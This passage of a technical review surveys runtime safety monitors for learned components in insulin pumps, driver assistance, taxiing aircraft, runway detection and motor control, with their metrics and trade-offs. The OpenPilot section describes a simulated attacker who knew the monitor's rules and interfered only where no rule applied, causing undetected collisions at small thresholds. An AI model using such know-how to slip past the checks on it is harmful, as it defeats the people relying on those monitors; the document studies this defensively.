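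|---|---|---|
| Twelve rules, learned thresholds | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 |
| Small neural network | 39.0% | 177 |
| Prediction from a physiological model | 4.3% | 123 |

The physiological model scored 0.96 on one simulator but prevented almost nothing, because it predicted only the next reading and its warnings came too late for insulin to act. The twelve rules gave about two hours' warning on average. The decision tree warned earliest, but it raised so many false alarms that it often gave the maximum dose to someone who didn't need it.

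Even the best monitor failed to prevent 46% of the hazards, partly because a pump can only add insulin. It cannot remove a dose already in the body or raise glucose directly. The monitor raised false alarms on about 1% or fewer of the harmless five-minute samples, but at least one occurred in 10% to 12% of the runs without a hazard, which for a patient is roughly one hazard-free night in nine.

### Thresholds for one patient or for everybody

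The thresholds in these results came from each patient's own simulated faults. The researchers also learned one shared set from 70% of the patients and tested it on the rest. With the shared thresholds, F1 scores for the three patients they report fell from 0.94–0.97 to 0.78–0.84. False alarms hardly changed, but missed hazards rose from at most 2% to 21–28%.

This is difficult in practice because a new patient has no recordings of faults. Zhou and colleagues suggest collecting several days of data, or simulating the patient from a medical profile, and fitting the thresholds offline. Fault-free recordings are not enough, because in the extended study thresholds learned from them missed 27% of hazards, compared with 2% for thresholds learned from faulty data.

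Several limits apply to all these numbers. Both controllers were conventional programs with no learned component. The monitor reads only the controller's inputs and outputs, so engineers could attach it unchanged to a learned controller, but the researchers did not test this. They also assumed that the glucose sensor was sound. A wrong reading would give the controller and the monitor the same false input. The simulated patients did not eat or exercise, although both strongly affect glucose. The same generator produced the faults for training and for the test runs, so the scores are little evidence of how well the monitor would detect other kinds of fault.

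Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used eight methods to train controllers that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated patients. Controllers that had stayed within the safety limits in training often broke them with new patients. A monitor that predicted each patient's glucose and steered the controller away from recommendations likely to end badly raised the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13% to 14% for two of the stronger methods.

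Kwon and colleagues took the medical limits and added margins by judgement instead of learning the thresholds. The medical limit for low glucose is 70 mg/dL, but the monitor treats a predicted value below 80 as unsafe, to allow for prediction errors. Severe low glucose begins at 54, and the monitor blocks all insulin and recommends carbohydrates when glucose is below 60, regardless of any prediction.

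Between 60 and 80, however, the predictive check is switched off because small errors in that range made the monitor overreact and repeatedly recommend carbohydrates. The researchers chose to trust the learned program there, which is a concern because that program is known to fail with unfamiliar patients. A less drastic remedy would be to have the monitor act only if the danger persists for several readings.

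### The same method on the road and on trial data

The extended study applied the method to OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system used in real cars. The hazards are getting too close to the vehicle ahead and stopping for no reason. The main quantity is *headway time*, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed. One of the six rules requires the car to slow down if the headway time is below a threshold and the car is closing in at an increasing rate.

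In 4,800 simulated driving runs with injected faults, the rules scored 0.97 with learned thresholds and 0.66 without. A baseline modelled on the system's own collision warning missed 90% of the hazards and scored 0.17. A neural network trained as a monitor scored 0.99, slightly better than the rules, whereas the rules had outperformed learned monitors in the pancreas study.

The learned thresholds for headway time were between two and three seconds, which agrees with the usual advice to drivers. The researchers also simulated an attacker who knew the rules and interfered only when no rule applied. Some of these attacks caused collisions without an alarm when the threshold was about one second or less, but none did with larger thresholds. The two-to-three-second thresholds were therefore large enough for these deliberate attacks too, even though they were learned from accidental faults.

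For the pancreas, the extended study added recordings from a clinical trial in which 168 people used a commercial system for six months. These recordings include real meals, exercise and sensor noise. The F1 score was 0.86, compared with 0.96 and 0.97 in simulation. The monitor predicted 99.5% of the serious episodes in the data, such as glucose below 54 mg/dL for at least 15 minutes. If it caught the other labelled hazards at a similar rate, about a quarter of its alarms were false. Because the data were recorded, the study could not test whether acting on the alarms would have helped the participants.

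### Locating the edge of safe performance

Fault recordings show where a system fails, but when the weak part is a neural network, engineers may first have to find out where it works. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) does this for an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple controller steers using these estimates.

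The researchers, from NASA and Boeing, used SYSAI, a statistical tool that runs the system in a flight simulator, fits a model to the results and uses the model to choose the next run. It concentrates on the boundary between success and failure, where one more run is most informative. Choosing runs selectively matters because each takes about three minutes of real time, so a thousand take two days.

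A run counted as a success if the aircraft always stayed within a threshold distance of the centreline. Almost no runs succeeded at a threshold of 30 feet, about half did at 40 feet, and all did at 50 feet. These are success rates only, and the width of the runway determines which threshold is safe. If the safe limit turned out to be 40 feet, developers would have to improve the network or restrict its use, because a monitor that stopped half of all runs would be of little value.

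Success at 40 feet also depended on the aircraft's starting position and heading. Separate limits on each would mark out a rectangle, which either includes unsafe corners or leaves out safe combinations. A 2024 follow-up by He and Schumann, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, describes a monitor that instead checks the starting position and heading against a fitted shape such as an ellipse.

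The analysis found conditions that an engineer might not have listed. The network had learned from images taken at 9 a.m. It did badly earlier in the morning, when the images were darker, and in the afternoon, when the aircraft's shadow fell across the runway. The first study found satisfactory performance only from about 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. The follow-up turned this into a rule that permits operation until 2.30 p.m. It also reports that performance drops after 2 p.m., so the rule seems to have no margin at the end of the window.

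A dark spot caused by dirt on the lens was harmless over much of the image but dangerous near the horizon and near the front wheel. Stopping the aircraft for any spot of a certain size would cause many needless stops, so the monitor compares the spot's position with a map of the sensitive areas. In the follow-up, it can switch to a second network that performs worse overall but is less sensitive to dirt.

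On a real runway, the monitor uses the network's own estimate of the distance from the centreline, so a steady but wrong estimate would satisfy many of the rules. The follow-up adds satellite navigation as a second source but treats it as unverified. Neither study reports how often the finished monitor caught a failure or raised a false alarm.

Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Monitoring of AI Models*, used a simpler version of this idea in a Renault factory, where a learned component inspects photographs of welds. They altered the brightness and blur of test images and set the monitor's limits where the component's accuracy fell sharply. In an independent test on 11,000 images, the monitor caught 90% to 100% of the degraded images but raised too many false alarms. The test checked only whether the monitor detected degraded images, so it does not show how many wrong inspections the monitor would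 have stopped.

### How long to wait before acting

A single wrong frame rarely causes harm, but Kaakai and Raffi point out that a persistent error can combine with other failures. Most rules therefore include a time window. A longer window reduces false alarms but delays the monitor's response.

A longer time window can reduce false alarms, but it delays detection. Suppose a detector runs at 20 frames a second and 1% of its frames contain a random error. A rule that fires on any bad frame would raise a false alarm about every five seconds. If the rule required three bad frames in a row, and the errors were independent, it would raise a false alarm about once in 14 hours. Waiting for the two extra frames would delay the alarm by 0.1 s, in which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m. Real errors are rarely independent, because fog or low sun affects many consecutive frames, so the actual reduction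 in false alarms is smaller. Engineers should measure it on recorded drives.

The NASA monitor tolerates a heading estimate outside ±10 degrees for up to 2 s, allows no more than three such lapses in 20 s, and raises an alarm if a large heading error lasts longer than 10 s. The limit on the number of lapses catches a network that keeps failing briefly, which a rule about single lapses would miss. For the alarm, an error counts as large when it exceeds 10 degrees and as corrected when it falls to 8 degrees, so an error that hovers around 10 degrees does not repeatedly reset the 10 s timer.

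At the monitor's speed limit of 5 m/s, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course drifts 8.7 m (28 feet) sideways during the 10 s window. If it began more than 12 feet from the centreline, it would pass the 40-foot limit before the alarm. The rule needs either a shorter window or a companion rule on position. The follow-up includes a companion rule that the aircraft must not keep pointing outwards for long near the edge of the runway.

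Hospitals have the best data on this trade-off, although their alarms monitor patients rather than learned components. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* used 94,575 hours of recordings from 3,430 patients to estimate how many low-oxygen alarms a ward would get at different alarm settings. The table gives alarms per patient per day.

| Delay before the alarm | Below 81% | Below 83% | Below 85% | Below 87% | Below 89% |
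|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 12.3 | 28.8 |
| 30 s | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 9.6 | 22.8 |
| 40 s | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 17.5 |

Increasing the delay from 20 to 40 s removes 44% of the alarms when the threshold is 85%. Lowering the threshold from 87% to 85% removes 61% when the delay is 20 s. A longer delay postpones every alarm by a known amount, including the real ones, while a lower threshold may mean no alarm at all for a patient who stays at 86%.

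Neither figure shows how many of the lost alarms mattered. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that another 10 s of delay would remove up to 42% of low-oxygen alarms, but warns that its data cannot separate patients who would have recovered from those who would have got worse. A team that tunes a window needs recordings with known outcomes, so that it can count how many useful warnings the window removes along with the unnecessary ones.

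Individual settings help here too. In *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings*, a study of intensive care, 10% of the patients caused more than half of the alarms at every setting. A longer delay for everyone would postpone warnings for the other 90% to reduce alarms from that 10%.

The right window length depends on how quickly the hazard develops. In the extended study, the average time from fault to hazard was about three hours for the artificial pancreas and 6.4 s for the car. The pancreas monitor did better when it evaluated a sequence of commands than when it evaluated each command separately, because one wrong dose rarely does harm. For the car, evaluating single commands worked better. *Synthesis of a Context-Aware Safety Monitor for an Artificial Pancreas System* (Ahmed, 2019) reports that an earlier version of the pancreas monitor raised 175 false alarms, compared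 with 649 for a baseline, but its warnings came 33 minutes later. Because the hazard takes hours to develop, the reduction in false alarms is probably worth the delay, though the delay uses up a large part of the time that insulin needs to work.

Another way to cut false alarms is to estimate how much time is left before the hazard. The extended study trained a neural network to do this and ignored alarms when the estimated time was longer than average. This removed 44% to 62% of the false alarms. For the pancreas, though, the estimates were wrong by 45 minutes on average, so some of the ignored alarms could have been urgent.

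A monitor can also use two windows together. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) predicts glucose over a short period, which is more accurate, and over a long one, which leaves more time to act. The system corrects gently when a hazard appears only in the long prediction, and faster when it appears in the short one. In simulation this prevented 92.8% of hazards, compared with 50.9% for a purely rule-based method. The system also plans a sequence of doses instead of giving a fixed response, so the two windows don't explain the whole improvement. The simulated patients did not eat or exercise either.

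Some harm builds up over a day even though no single episode is alarming. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) extends Signal Temporal Logic with an operator that adds up the time a condition holds, even if that time is not continuous. For the artificial pancreas, its rules require that in any 24 hours glucose is below 70 mg/dL for less than 4% of the time, or about 58 minutes, and above 180 mg/dL for less than 25%. Such a rule reacts far too slowly to stop an overdose, but it can expose a controller that lets glucose dip every hour and corrects it just before a faster rule would fire.

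## When no rule can be written by hand

The insulin rules, which outperformed learned monitors in simulation, compare quantities that the device measures or calculates. A car has no such measurement of whether a person is beside the lane, which is why it uses a neural network. A monitor of that network can therefore rarely check the safety property directly.

### Between a safety property and sensor data

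At 50 km/h on a dry road, the lidar braking rule fires when an object is within 23 m. In city traffic, a car often follows another at a gap of one second, or 14 m, so under this rule it would brake hard behind almost every vehicle. The team can fix this by adding the closing speed, calculated from successive lidar distances, to the rule. When both cars travel at 50 km/h, the closing speed is zero and the rule no longer fires.

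The repair doesn't help at the kerb. Suppose a person and a post of about the same size stand 1 m from the lane. The lidar measures the same distance and closing speed for both, but the car should slow down only for the person, who may step out. If the rule slows the car for both, the car will drive slowly along every street with posts. If the rule slows it for neither, the car may be going too fast to stop if the person steps out.

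A rule over raw camera pixels is no better, because a white coat and a black coat give opposite values at the same pixel, and the values all change when the person wearing the coat takes a step sideways. Engineers could also write a rule about the inside of the network, such as "neuron 212 must stay below 3.1". A program can easily check that rule, but the engineers could not trace it to a hazard or work out what safety margin it leaves. It might also become meaningless after retraining, because two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, as Ferreira and colleagues point out.

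Engineers therefore settle for indirect evidence about whether they can trust the network at this moment. They can still use the hazard analysis to determine when an error would matter. Ferreira and colleagues describe two methods that could help with this. One searches for the combinations of speed and distance at which a detector's error would break a formal safety rule. The other adapts FMEA to classifiers by rating how severe each possible confusion would be. A monitor could then be strict about a pedestrian 20 m ahead and lenient about one 150 m away. When the survey appeared, nobody had yet tried this for runtime monitors of learned components.

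### What practitioners report

*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who work on safety-critical machine learning. Eight came from five companies, in telecommunications, car making, automated driving, industrial cameras and deep learning for small devices. The other two were academics who had worked in industry. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 challenges in six groups.

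Five interviewees had trouble defining what a monitor should check. One wanted to know which score would show that the network had classified an object correctly. Another agreed that confidence was important but could not say what might go wrong with it. Four could see only the model's inputs and outputs, in one case because the supplier would not reveal the details. A team with only that access can't monitor the network's internal values.

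Another obstacle was that cars have little computing power to spare. One interviewee thought the monitor might need its own device. A slow monitor can also make the whole system miss its deadlines. The same interviewee noted that a monitor rejects some correct detections. For example, if a detector finds 95% of pedestrians and the monitor accepts 95% of those detections, the planning software receives detections for only about 90% of pedestrians.

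The interviewees found little guidance on learned components in safety standards, so their companies often relied on a conventional monitor to make the system safe. One objected that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor instead", when both should contribute. A Simplex architecture is designed to move the burden of proof to a simple monitor, but this works only if the monitor can detect the hazard on its own, as a lidar can detect an obstacle. If the monitor only estimates whether the network is reliable, part of the risk stays with the network. Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the network and the monitor, which might also make the monitor faster and less restrictive.

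Ten interviews can't show how common these problems are, and the companies' own contacts proposed the interview candidates. Newer studies are larger but less specific. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, and 77% said they monitored their systems. The share across the industry may be lower, since an earlier survey of 188 practitioners found that most models in use had no monitoring.

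About a third of the 91 respondents described their difficulties. Extra work and cost, including false alarms, made up 40% of the problems they mentioned, and setting up the monitor, including its thresholds, another 31%. The survey was not limited to safety-critical systems, and respondents most often mentioned education, engineering and healthcare as their fields. Only 16% said they usually found and fixed a problem in less than a day, whereas a monitor in a car has to act within a fraction of a second.

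Literature reviews suggest that research has not fully addressed these complaints. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 publications and found that the publications often overlook practitioners' difficulties and offer few monitors that engineers can adapt. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), which pools interviews with 126 people and surveys of 720, still lists safety among the areas that monitoring covers poorly.

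### Three kinds of indirect evidence

Dario and colleagues sort the available monitors by the evidence they use: the operating conditions, the input's resemblance to the training data, or the network's response to the input. Their example is a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

An ODD monitor checks whether the system is operating under the conditions its designers intended. For the landing aircraft, the rules require a distance to the runway of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a descent angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. Four more rules limit the sideways angle, roll, pitch and yaw.

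When the aircraft is 2 nautical miles (3,704 m) away, the permitted angles correspond to heights between about 142 and 246 m above the runway. At a height of 260 m the angle is 4.0 degrees, so the monitor rejects the image before the network processes it.

Engineers can write and review such rules by hand, but only for conditions that the system can measure. The designers of the landing system also required clear daylight and no fog, but the image collection that Dario and colleagues used has no weather records. Their monitor therefore checks only position and orientation. The researchers also used these limits to filter the 12,212 training images, keeping the 64% that met them.

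An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor detects inputs unlike those in the training data. Dario and colleagues measure four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the number of edges. They fit a smooth curve to the training values of each property and set limits that exclude the extremes.

A simpler version needs only a sorted list. Suppose a team measures the brightness of 1,000 training images on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It ignores the ten darkest and the ten brightest, and the remaining values run from 0.22 to 0.81. The monitor then rejects any image outside that range, such as a night image with a brightness of 0.15.

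For each property, these limits reject 2% of ordinary images by design. If the monitor checks four properties and they vary independently, it would reject 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%, of ordinary images. At 20 frames a second, that is more than one rejection a second, so the monitor needs a time window like those in the previous section. Wider limits would also help, but they would admit more unusual images.

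Checking each property separately can also miss combinations that are absent from the training data. If the training data contain dark, sharp night images and bright, blurred foggy ones, a dark and blurred image can pass both the brightness check and the edge check. An image of an overturned lorry in good light also passes all four checks.

Engineers can detect unfamiliar content by training a second network, an *autoencoder*, to compress and rebuild images. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy triggers an alarm. But the images it rebuilds badly may not be the ones that the monitored network gets wrong.

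The *model scope* is the set of inputs on which a network is correct. Nobody can list this set, so a model-scope monitor looks for signs in the network's own response that an input is outside it. Dario and colleagues use a *box monitor*. They run the network on the training images, keep only its correct detections and record the raw values just before the output. They then group similar records and store the smallest and largest of each value in each group. These ranges define a box.

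Here is an invented example with only two values per detection.

| Group | Values for correct detections | Box |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2.1, 0.4), (2.3, 0.7), (2.6, 0.9) | First value 2.1 to 2.6, second 0.4 to 0.9 |
| B | (5.0, 3.1), (5.2, 3.0), (5.4, 3.6) | First value 5.0 to 5.4, second 3.0 to 3.6 |

A new detection with the values (2.5, 0.5) falls in box A, so the monitor accepts it. One with (3.8, 2.0) falls in neither box, so the monitor rejects it. Without the grouping, a single box around all six records would have accepted it. The check takes only a few comparisons, so it suits a small computer. But it examines only the objects that the network reports, so it cannot detect the error if the network misses a person altogether.

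Other model-scope monitors set a minimum confidence score, run the network several times with random parts switched off to see how much the answers vary, or check for objects that suddenly vanish. The last check is closest to a hand-written rule, because an engineer can explain why a pedestrian should not disappear in the middle of a road.

The choice also affects maintenance. An ODD rule about the angle of descent remains valid after the developers retrain the network, although they should test whether the network still works throughout the permitted range. Brightness limits need updating when the training data change. The boxes need rebuilding after every retraining, because the network's internal values will have changed.

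### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

An input's difference from the training data is an unreliable sign of danger. A network may recognise a pedestrian in an unfamiliar winter coat, because the shape is still that of a person, yet miss someone in ordinary clothes and ordinary light for no reason that anybody can find. Attackers can exploit this. Ferreira and colleagues mention black lines painted on a road that a network mistakes for lane markings.

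Suppose a detector processes 1,000 images. It gets 45 wrong among the 900 that resemble the training data, and 30 wrong among the 100 that are unusual. A flawless out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor would reject exactly the 100 unusual images. It would stop 30 of the 75 errors, or 40%, and throw away 70 correct results. Better recognition of unusual images can't change these figures, because the monitor already identifies them perfectly.

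The runway detector was still right on about 71% of images with heavy artificial fog, so rejecting all such images would discard many correct results. Rejecting them may still be sensible if fog is rare and the pilot can take over. It is less sensible for a delivery robot that has to work outdoors all winter. The team has to use the hazard analysis to decide whether to reject unusual images, because the statistics only show that an image is rare.

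### Learning rules that people can read

Some researchers try to derive rules from data while keeping them as readable as ODD rules. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) does this with *fuzzy rules*, which can apply to a situation to varying degrees.

They ran an object detector on BDD100K, a public collection of driving images, and recorded whether it missed anything in each image. They described each image by weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast, clearness and whether it was blurred. A learning program then grouped similar conditions. It represented each group by a typical example, the *prototype*, and learned whether the detector was reliable in that group. The degree to which an image belongs to a group is

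μ = 1 / (1 + d²/σ²)

where d is the distance from the prototype and σ is the spread of the group. At the prototype itself μ is 1. At a distance of σ it is 0.5, and at 3σ it is 0.1.

The program learned ten groups, and therefore ten rules, from 6,127 images. Two of the rules describe conditions in which the detector is unreliable: a clear night on a city street with very low brightness, and an overcast day on a city street with a particular combination of brightness, contrast and clearness. The researchers wrote both as exclusions in a standard format for describing an ODD. The rules class a snowy city street in daytime as reliable, although an engineer writing exclusions by hand would probably have started with snow.

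The exclusions are less precise than they look. The night rule gives a brightness of 18.167, a contrast of 2.18 and a clearness of 0.12, values that no later image is likely to match exactly. The fuzzy formula determines how close an image must be, but the readable text omits this. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that one example may not represent a whole group well.

They then tested the rules as a runtime monitor on new images that met the written ODD. The monitor rejected correct results in only 1.4% of images. But it caught missed objects in just 1.75% of images and failed to catch them in about 40%, so it stopped roughly one error in 24. It caught none of the most dangerous errors, in which the system missed a stopped car directly ahead. The abstract claims that the monitor increased safety more than other monitors did, which does not fit these results.

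The researchers argue that little was left to gain because the ODD already excluded the bad conditions. This can't be the main reason, since about 40% of the remaining images still contained a missed object. More likely, weather and lighting alone don't determine which objects a detector misses. It also matters whether a parked van hides half of a car, and none of the inputs describes that.

The rules were more useful in the safety analysis before deployment. The researchers estimated how often the detector would miss a stopped car under the permitted conditions. Assuming one such car every 500 m, a speed of 40 km/h and ten frames a second, they got about one miss in 2,000 frames, or one roughly every three minutes. The calculation assumes that each miss causes a crash, but in their design the tracking software loses a car only after nine misses in a row, and a crash takes five more. A realistic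 estimate would need data on how often long runs of misses occur.

### Training a monitor on degraded data

In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) keep a different part of the process readable, the accuracy requirements. Engineers set these for each mode of operation, and a second network learns to recognise when the input is too poor for the first to meet them.

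Their example is a network that reads speed limit signs. It is right 98% of the time on clean images. The researchers expected fog, spray and dirt to cause trouble, so they added artificial haze and blur. The haze formula mixes each pixel value x with a haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

With ε = 0.4 and a haze value of 200, a dark pixel of 50 becomes 110 and a bright pixel of 150 becomes 170. The difference between them shrinks from 100 to 60, which makes the digits on the sign harder to read.

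The researchers combined five levels of haze with five levels of blur and applied each of the 25 combinations to 4,110 images, producing 25 sets with 102,750 images in total. For each set, they measured the sign reader's accuracy and assigned a response.

| Accuracy on the set | Response | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | Drive normally | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Limit the top speed | 7 |
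| Below 40% | Stop or hand over to a person | 3 |

They then trained the monitor, also a neural network, to assign a single image to one of these three classes. It chose correctly for 92% of the test images, compared with 60% for a monitor that always answers "drive normally".

The 92% is probably optimistic. The researchers shuffled the degraded images before dividing them into training and test data, so different versions of the same photograph could end up in both. The haze and blur were also artificial and uniform across each image, whereas real dirt covers only part of a lens. The data included no images of snow stuck to a sign.

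The label describes a whole set of images, so the monitor estimates how badly an image is degraded. Even a perfect score would not mean that it detects misread signs. In the "drive normally" class, the sign reader may be wrong up to 30% of the time, and the monitor raises no alarm for those errors. The 70% and 40% limits were examples, and a real team would have to derive its own from the consequences of obeying a wrong speed limit.

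The method provides a traceable link from accuracy to response, so an assessor can question the 40% limit without understanding the monitor's internal values. But the engineers still have to justify a second neural network, and the experiment did not test whether slowing down or stopping in time would have prevented an accident.

### An industrial case: motor control

Learned components can also replace ordinary sensors, and there the gap between the data and the safety property is narrower. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes an electric motor controller from the chip maker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS. The controller needs the angle of the rotor, the part that turns, to drive the motor. At higher speeds, a neural network estimates this angle from currents and voltages, which saves the cost and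 space of a position sensor.

The team first simulated errors in the angle estimate to find how large they could be while the motor's speed stayed within 2% of its target, allowing deviations of up to 10 ms. Some errors of 5 to 10 degrees were acceptable, but the team set the limit at 3 degrees to leave a margin. It also translated the ODD step by step, from limits on the motor's speed and torque to the amount of noise that the network should tolerate in its current and voltage readings.

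Next, the team disturbed the inputs. More than 95% of the estimates stayed within 3 degrees when readings were briefly missing or frozen, or when their scale was wrong by up to 5%. But a constant offset could push the estimates outside that limit. The monitor should therefore detect offsets and ignore a few missing readings, which look unusual but do no harm.

The researchers compared four OOD detectors. Two measure how far an input lies from typical training data, and one of these uses a simplified calculation that suits a small chip. The other two estimate how common such inputs were in training, one with a smooth curve and the other with histograms. The table shows roughly what share of inputs each detector flagged. The ideal share is close to 100% in the first three rows, which use the strongest disturbance tested, and close to zero in the last row.

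| Condition | Distance | Simplified distance | Smooth curve | Histograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 20% | 5% | 50% | 65% |
| Random noise | 90% | 42% | 95% | 100% |
| Readings shifted in time | 78% | 5% | 75% | 65% |
| Low load, where no alarm is wanted | Up to 45% | Up to 35% | Up to 75% | Up to 90% |

No detector was good enough for every fault. The histograms were best at finding offsets and noise but raised the most false alarms at low load. The simplified distance raised the fewest but missed nearly all offsets and time shifts. The tests used a small motor with a top speed of 6,000 revolutions per minute, so the figures may differ for a car's drive motor.

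Scholz and colleagues conclude that OOD detection may not be sufficient and suggest adding system-level sanity checks. They don't specify any, but several follow from the physics of a motor. The network outputs the sine and cosine of the angle separately, and their squares must add up to 1. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.8 pass this check, but 0.6 and 0.5 fail because they don't correspond to any angle. Another check can limit how far the angle changes between readings. At 6,000 revolutions per minute, the rotor turns 36 degrees in a millisecond, so a measured change of 90 degrees in that time must be an error.

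An estimate that is always 5 degrees too high would pass both checks, and of all the faults, the four detectors handled constant offsets worst. Engineers can instead check the inputs for offsets. In a typical three-phase motor, the three phase currents sum to zero, for example 10, −4 and −6 amperes. If one sensor reads 0.5 amperes too high, the sum becomes 0.5 amperes. A hand-written rule can catch this fault with two additions and a comparison, provided each phase has its own sensor.

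## Measuring what a monitor catches and what it costs

The rule that adds up three motor currents takes almost no computation to run. Before relying on this or any other monitor, a team still has to find out how many wrong outputs it stops and how many correct ones it rejects. Engineers measure this by running the component and the monitor together on test cases with known answers. Each case has one of four outcomes.

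| | Monitor rejects the output | Monitor accepts the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Counts towards safety gain | Counts towards residual hazard |
| Output is correct | Counts towards availability cost | Normal operation |

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced the three metrics in the table. In their simplest form, each is a share of all n test cases:

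safety gain = wrong outputs rejected / n

residual hazard = wrong outputs accepted / n

availability cost = correct outputs rejected / n

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the component's error rate. A safety gain of 4% is therefore excellent if the component is wrong in 5% of cases and poor if it is wrong in 20%. Dividing the safety gain by the error rate gives the *recall*, the share of errors that the monitor catches. Dividing the availability cost by the share of correct outputs gives the *false positive rate*.

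A monitor's accuracy, the share of cases in which it makes the right decision, is a misleading score because most of the component's outputs are correct. If a component is wrong in 1% of cases, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate even though it misses every error.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues measured the three metrics on their runway detector, with an ODD monitor for the aircraft's position, an OOD monitor for image statistics and a box monitor for the network's internal values. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. Each image contained one runway, and the network had to draw a box around it. The researchers counted the network's box as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two covered. The usual threshold is 50%, so some of the errors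 are probably boxes in roughly the right place.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Box | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% |
| ODD and box | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| OOD and box | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

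The network got about 447 images wrong. The three monitors together caught 215 of these errors and missed 232. They also rejected 688 of the 1,765 images that the network got right, so only about one in four of their 903 alarms was justified.

A monitor that rejected 903 images at random would have caught about 182 errors, only 33 fewer than the three real monitors caught. Among the images they accepted, the network was still wrong on 17.7%, compared with 20.2% with no monitor. The box monitor was the most selective, catching almost twice as many errors as random rejection would have. The other two did barely better than chance. This comparison slightly undervalues the ODD monitor, whose purpose is to keep the system within its intended conditions. If the aircraft approaches at a forbidden angle and the network finds the runway anyway, the rejection counts against the monitor.

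Using no monitor would give the highest accuracy. Accepting every image is correct 79.8% of the time, while the three monitors together are correct only 58.4% of the time.

Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other. Their separate safety gains add up to 12.7%, and their combined gain is 9.7%, so they catch largely different errors. The table also shows that pairing the ODD monitor with the box monitor gains as much safety as pairing it with the OOD monitor, while rejecting far fewer correct outputs. But the researchers conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical systems.

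### Perfect scores from rejecting everything

In a second experiment, the researchers degraded the same images with blur, fog, excess brightness and random noise, each at several strengths. Under noise, the OOD monitor left no residual hazard.

| Noise | Network wrong | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% | 99.8% |
| Medium | 60.0% | 0% | 40.0% | 100% |
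| Heavy | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 100% |

An alarm that was always on would have scored the same. The availability cost falls as the noise gets worse, but only because the network produces fewer correct outputs for the monitor to reject.

Rejecting everything is sensible under heavy noise, where the network was wrong four times out of five. Dario and colleagues accept the high rejection rates because such images are rare in practice. Rejecting everything is harder to justify under light noise, where the network was still right on 68% of images. Under medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the same monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors. A single average over all the degraded images would hide both the needless rejections and the missed errors, so a team should calculate the metrics separately for each condition.

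### From wrong images to accidents

Counting images treats every error as equally dangerous, but a detector that misses a pedestrian on the pavement for one frame usually does no harm. Guerin and colleagues' general definitions therefore use two scores for what happens after an output. S measures safety over the rest of the run, and M measures progress with the mission.

safety gain = average of (S with monitor − S without monitor)

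residual hazard = average of (S with a perfect component − S with monitor)

availability cost = average of (M without monitor − M with monitor)

The safety gain can now be negative, because a monitor can make things worse.

The researchers compared the two ways of counting in a simulation in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car when image contrast was too low or an object suddenly appeared ahead. They ran the scene 53 times with image faults such as smoke and sun flare. When they counted frame by frame, the monitor looked good, with a safety gain of 18.7%, a residual hazard of 6.0% and an availability cost of 6.5%.

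The monitor did much worse when measured by accidents. Without it, about eight of the 53 runs ended in a collision, and the monitor prevented half of those collisions. It also cut the car's availability by 80%. Braking ended the run in this simulation, so a single false alarm stopped the car for good. The monitor raised a false alarm in 6.5% of frames, or about one in 15, and each run had 220 frames. The simulated car also stopped instantly, so a real one might have avoided fewer collisions.

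Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, found a similar gap for a drone making an emergency landing in a city. A neural network labels each part of a camera image as road, building, tree and so on, and the drone looks for areas free of roads, cars and buildings. The monitor checks the most promising area. If the monitor rejects it, the drone tries the next, and if none is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute on the spot.

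The simplest monitor runs the network again on a sharper image of the chosen landing area. The strictest monitor also runs it ten times with random parts switched off, and rejects areas where an unsafe label remains plausible. The researchers gave each landing area a hazard score from 0 to 1 and measured how far each monitor lowered the average score on 70 images.

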